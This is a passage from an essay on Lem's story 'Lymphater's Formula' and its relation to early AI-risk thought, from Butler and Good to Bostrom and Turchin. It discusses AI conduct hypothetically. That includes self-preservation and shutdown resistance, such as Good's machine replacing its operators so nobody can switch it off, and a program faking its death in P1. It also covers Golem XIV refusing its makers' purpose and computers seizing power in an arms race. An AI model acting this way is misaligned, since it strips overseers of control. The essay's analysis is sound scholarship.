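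The syndrome makes better sense as a conflict between two human values that Lymphater holds, curiosity and loyalty to his species. He spent the best eleven years of his life finding out whether such a mind was possible, and he still remembers the happiness of those years as a fire in his chest, but the answer appalled him. Jarzębski calls morality the truly human contribution to the history of the world. If that is right, Lymphater needed no justification from nature to side with his own species.

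Krywak is more convincing in calling the being indifferent to people rather than hostile. People do not get in its way and it has no use for them, while they would want it only as a servant. The comparison with eels supports this, although the being shows a little warmth when it congratulates Lymphater and promises to remember him. But Krywak adds that people have no rational cause for their terror, and Lymphater gives one in his remark about caterpillars and wolves, since an indifferent being is safe only for those who stay out of its way.

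### Whether the being was bound to return

Lymphater, Krywak and the being all regard its return as inevitable. They reason that because it can be built, someone will build it, so destroying it is pointless.

Krywak begins with a general rule that whatever can be done will be done sooner or later. The rule is false, because almost none of the novels that someone could write in Polish will ever exist. It fits the formula better than it fits novels, since separate people can make the same discovery. For Jarzębski, the nightmare in the story is that the formula in a sense already exists, hidden in nature, and someone has only to find it again. Lymphater says that in all mathematics people merely discover what they seem to create.

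A simple model shows what else the being takes for granted when it talks of two hundred or a thousand years. Suppose that in any given year there is a probability p that someone finds the formula. The probability that nobody has found it after n years is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of discovering the formula in any given year, is 1 per cent, the chance that nobody has found it is about 37 per cent after one hundred years, 13 per cent after two hundred and 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Discovery becomes practically certain, but only because p never falls. If p starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, perhaps because governments forbid the research or scientists lose interest, there is a 13 per cent chance that nobody ever finds the formula. Humanity might also die out before anyone finds it.

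Lymphater's history suggests that p is small, since he needed a jeep accident in South America, an ant specialist who had changed his mind, and an inheritance. Yet he does a lot to raise p. He withholds the equations, but he tells a stranger in a café about the link between catalysis and the coagulation of protein, which he considers the greatest secret in the universe. Years earlier he had told the idea to Van Gaelis, who did not dismiss it as mere fantasy.

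Somebody would also have to let the being live. It expects the next inventor to destroy the prototype too, and if every inventor did so, it could be built many times without ever surviving. It takes comfort from the early branches of the human family, most of which died out before one succeeded. But those branches are equally good evidence that a gifted species can vanish, as are the Mesozoic reptiles in Lymphater's own theory. The being says a higher species can no longer disappear, which is odd given that it is destroyed that same night.

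Even if the being did return for good, destroying it would have been pointless only if the final outcome is all that matters. A doctor who gives a patient ten more years has not failed just because the patient then dies. A thousand years may make no difference to the being, but for people it is about forty generations, each of which would still have its own questions to answer. But those generations would also go without whatever the being could have done for them.

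Delay can also give people time to prepare by working out what they want from such a mind and on what conditions to switch it on, and it can let more than one person have a say. Lymphater decided for three billion people in a single night, and he has made no such preparations since. He cannot publish a proper warning without pointing others to the formula, and nobody believes him anyway, so he spends the years he has gained checking the journals.

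## What the story anticipates about superintelligence, and what it does not

By 1961, several people had shared the story's worry that machines might supersede humanity, and the worry was almost a century old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments that AI might bring catastrophe, starts with an 1863 essay in which the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were "creating our own successors". Butler wanted anyone who wished the species well to destroy every machine, and Lymphater destroys his one machine for much the same reason. The next entry is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one.

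Before Lem's story appeared, researchers had described how machines might surpass their makers. In lectures of 1949, John von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive". Warren McCulloch wrote in 1952 that a sufficiently complex machine that could learn might make other machines better adapted to their surroundings. Lymphater names both men among those whose work he decided to ignore. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

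I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, took the idea further. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and Good thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving humans.

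In 1960 Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*. He argued that machines can exceed their designers and may act too fast for anyone to correct them, so people should be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it.

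Some of this work was hard to find, since von Neumann's lectures were not published until 1966 and Good's paper was a research report for IBM. Wiener's article was the easiest to find. Lem certainly knew of Wiener, since Lymphater talks about him, but there is no evidence that Lem had read the article, or Turing or Good on this subject, or that his story influenced Good's later work. Cybernetics had given all of them similar ideas to work with.

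### Growth without an explosion

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, four years after the story. An ultraintelligent machine, by Good's definition, far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Suppose that the first redesign takes a time T, and that each later one takes a fraction q of the time the last one took. Even an endless series of redesigns would then be finished after

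T + qT + q²T + … = T / (1 − q).

If T is one year and q is one half, the total is two years. Good did not give this formula, and real machines would run into physical limits or harder problems first, but the formula shows how a steady series of improvements could lead to something like an explosion.

The being grows in a different way. Its knowledge spreads at the speed of light, c, so after a time t it covers a sphere with a volume of

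V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

A superhuman mind appears suddenly in the story, but it does not improve itself. Only its knowledge grows, and proportionally that growth slows. The sphere of its knowledge becomes eight times as large between the end of its first hour and the end of its second, but would grow by only about 3 per cent in the year after its hundredth birthday. As far as the reader can tell, the being never becomes cleverer than it is when it first speaks. A cleverer mind would require the second version of the formula, which is also the last, so a chain of successors would end after one step.

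Lem came closer to later experience when he wrote about a builder who does not understand his own wiring diagram. Developers of today's neural networks choose a design and a training method, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody can understand just by reading them. The Russian futurist Alexey Turchin, in *AI safety in the age of neural networks* (2016), points out that someone who can see all the weights may still not know which to change to improve the system. Turchin expected this to slow self-improvement, because the AI would have the same difficulty with its own weights.

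The being is less mysterious than one might expect of such a mind. It speaks in plain sentences, and Lymphater seems to follow most of what it tells him, though he cannot imagine the second version. The ocean in *Solaris*, from the same year, is a much better example of an intelligence that people cannot understand.

### Lymphater's rival and machines that learn

Around 1960, engineers could see two ways to make an intelligent machine. They could imitate the physiology of the brain, or analyse the activities people call intelligent and get a machine to perform them. Lymphater rejects the first as a repetition of evolution's mistakes and has no interest in the second. He also rejects learning, which could be part of either approach.

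Lymphater's rival Van Gaelis has spent ten years on a machine that learns. Before Lymphater goes to ask for help, Shentarl tells him his proposal implies that Van Gaelis has wasted those years and can only produce "electronic idiots". Lymphater hesitates, then agrees. He grants that nobody had made a closer model of the brain, though its value was purely theoretical.

AI has developed as Van Gaelis's work did, through machines that learn. In 1950 Turing proposed that engineers build something like a child's mind and educate it, rather than program an adult mind. Van Gaelis's machine, with the reactions of a fourteen-month-old, fits that description well. Today's leading systems learn from enormous quantities of text, images and other data, and from practice on tasks. Lem gave Van Gaelis a Nobel Prize, and in 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the prize in physics for work that made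 machine learning with neural networks possible.

An AI that learns from human writing picks up human concepts and errors along with the facts. Its developers can choose what to show it and can study weaker versions first, whereas Lymphater could do neither. The being he creates gets ahead of everyone within a day, without using any data. Turchin argues that a single neural network that stopped exchanging information with the world would be unlikely to get far ahead of it, because neural networks need large amounts of data and new ideas from outside.

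Lymphater's machine breaks Samuel's rule that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Whether a trained system breaks the rule is less clear, but the rule is little comfort, because Samuel's own checkers program beat him even though he had put in the rules of the game and a method of learning.

### Indifference and the off switch

Lymphater designs the being to know things but gives it no purpose, and its one wish, that the second version should exist, surprises him. Good and Wiener had already seen that someone would have to choose a machine's aims carefully, but Lem leaves this problem out. He also does not explain where the wish comes from. It cannot simply follow from the being's knowledge, because two minds could know the same facts and want different things.

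Lem was, however, ahead of most writers of his time in imagining a superintelligence that is indifferent to people. Čapek's robots rebel, as do the machines in many later stories, but Lymphater fears a being that would remove people without hating them, as people remove caterpillars. In a 2008 paper, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it could find another use for the atoms in people's bodies. Lymphater's being has no known use for anything people have, so it would endanger them only if they got in its way.

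Lymphater also feared that people would come to depend on the being's answers. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), also on lukeprog's timeline, is about machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They interfere in everything people do and lobotomize those who resist. Lem's version is subtler because the being would only have to answer questions. Lymphater assumes that people who accept its answers will soon leave all their other decisions to it, but a patient can accept a doctor's diagnosis and still decide whether to have the operation.

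Lymphater sees destroying the machine as the only safeguard. In another 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Good later doubted that this would work. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he says that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest good pay for them, and eventually replace them with robots so that nobody could switch it off.

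The being does not try to talk Lymphater out of his decision, though it might have succeeded. It had access to his thoughts and an answer to every human problem, so it was in an excellent position to bargain. It could also have hidden what it was. If it had not told him that humanity was dispensable, he might have gone on thinking it was just an unusually clever machine. By contrast, the program in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) fakes its own death to gather strength in secret.

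The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, because it can usually do more for the goal if it survives. The being does not try to survive, but it may still be consistent with this argument. Survival is useful to an agent only if it makes the goal more likely or brings it closer. The being is certain that other inventors will come, and it does not mind waiting a thousand years, so it believes it loses nothing by being destroyed. The odds of rediscovery do not justify that certainty, and a more careful planner would have tried to stay alive in case nobody repeated the work.

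Lymphater can destroy the being because it occupies a single building, nobody else knows about it, and it is less than a day old. An AI model today is a set of files that its developers can run in many places at once and a thief can copy. Destroying one computer would achieve very little, because anyone with another copy could bring the model back without having to rediscover how to make it.

### The missing competitors

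Lymphater builds the being with his own money and answers to nobody. Institutions appear in the story only as obstacles. His university dismisses him, an American institute turns him down, and a man named Corvaiss refuses to publish his work. Di Filippo writes that Lem seems to have little faith in organizations or mass efforts, and that his protagonists are all loners. The lone inventor suits a story told as a confession in a café, but he is a poor forecast, because the strongest AI systems come from companies with large staffs and huge data centres. Turchin allowed that a project in a basement might still succeed if it had a superior "master algorithm of intelligence", which is roughly what Lymphater has.

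More surprisingly, Lymphater has no competitors. He fears that someone will repeat his work, but he never imagines two governments or companies racing to build such an intelligence first. Lem had already described a similar race in his detective novel *The Investigation* (1959). In a passage that Turchin quotes, a scientist called Sciss predicts that once both superpowers have nuclear missiles, the only thing left to improve will be the commanders' brains. Since human brains cannot be improved, he reasons, each side will build a strategic computer.

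Sciss compares these computers to chess machines. One that calculates ten moves ahead always beats one that calculates eight or nine, so each side must keep enlarging its own. A larger computer needs more data and more influence over society. It might need a certain kind of steel, for example, and ask for loans to produce it. If a parliament stops to debate the loans, the other side gains the lead, so parliaments will eventually lose their say. Each computer's first demand will be for its own enlargement. In the end, Sciss predicts, the Earth will be a chessboard on which two mechanical players move people as pawns.

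In this account, each side gives power to machines because it is afraid of falling behind, and nobody has to want the machines to have it. This pressure is missing from "Lymphater's Formula". Lymphater could stop when he chose to because he was not racing anyone.

Sciss wanted an agreement whatever the sacrifice, considering even ruin a lesser evil than the mechanical chess game. An agreement between competitors could restrain all of them, which Lymphater could not do by destroying his own machine. It would work only if all the serious competitors joined and could check on one another.

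### From the being to Golem XIV

Three years after the story, Lem returned to superhuman thinking machines in his nonfiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He discusses the "intelligence amplifier", an idea of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, which would do for thought what a crane does for muscle. An amplifier is a tool for people to use, whereas Lymphater thinks it absurd to expect any service from the being. But Lem also saw that people might have to use such machines without knowing how they reached their conclusions, and he warned of "electrocracy", or rule by machines. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, an online essay, the book "sank with little trace", and Lem was still lamenting this some thirty years later.

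The character in Lem's other work most like the being is Golem XIV, a military supercomputer that turns to philosophy. Wikipedia's *Golem XIV* dates the first part of the book to 1973 and the whole to 1981. Krywak calls the being a kind of prototype of Golem in passing, without arguing for it, but there is a good case for the comparison. Both far surpass human beings, lecture them on evolution and have no interest in ruling them. In the second of its two lectures, available in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, Golem describes levels of intelligence above its own, much as the second version of the formula stands above the being.

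Golem's origins are almost the opposite of the being's. In *Potwór z Massachusetts*, Bereś (2015) explains that the Pentagon orders Golem from a research institute, which completes it around 2025 as the fourteenth in a line of Golems. It is meant to be the "Ultimate Strategist", an electronic commander of the American armed forces in a total war. This is nearly the machine that Sciss predicted. Golem has the institution, the competitors and the assigned purpose that the being lacks. Its name is an acronym that includes the words "Ethically Stabilized", so its makers evidently thought about its values too.

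Golem's makers fail anyway. Golem announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's military doctrine, and it does not change its position even under threat of dismantling, much as the being stays calm when Lymphater decides to destroy it. Lem had by now considered how to give a superior mind a purpose, and he was pessimistic. He thought a mind that could think so far beyond its makers would also reconsider what they had asked it to do. That is a novelist's guess, and nobody has shown that intelligence has this effect, but it does answer anyone who thinks Lymphater's only mistake was forgetting to give the being an aim.

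### The story in writing on AI safety

Searches for the story's title have found no work on AI safety that cites it. Such work may exist, but the story has clearly had little influence on the field. It was hard to find in English before 2021, and by then the main arguments about superintelligence were well established.

lukeprog's timeline, which runs to 1993 and does not pretend to be complete, includes neither Lem nor Wiener. When a reader of the timeline doubted that such history was worth the effort, lukeprog answered that it could help to show how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. "Lymphater's Formula" would be a useful example, though not a pure one, since Lem had learned from the same cyberneticists as everyone else. *The Investigation* has a stronger claim to a place. The timeline's first entry for a military race to build superintelligent machines is from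 1966, seven years after Lem's novel.

Turchin's post treats Lem as a forecaster, but only on the basis of *The Investigation*. Turchin distinguishes a slow takeoff, in which AI improves over years and rivals can keep up, from a hard takeoff, in which one system leaves the rest behind within days or weeks. The post uses Sciss's two growing computers as its example of a slow takeoff. It cites nothing by Lem for a hard takeoff, though "Lymphater's Formula" would have been an obvious choice, since its machine surpasses all of humanity on the day its inventor switches it on.
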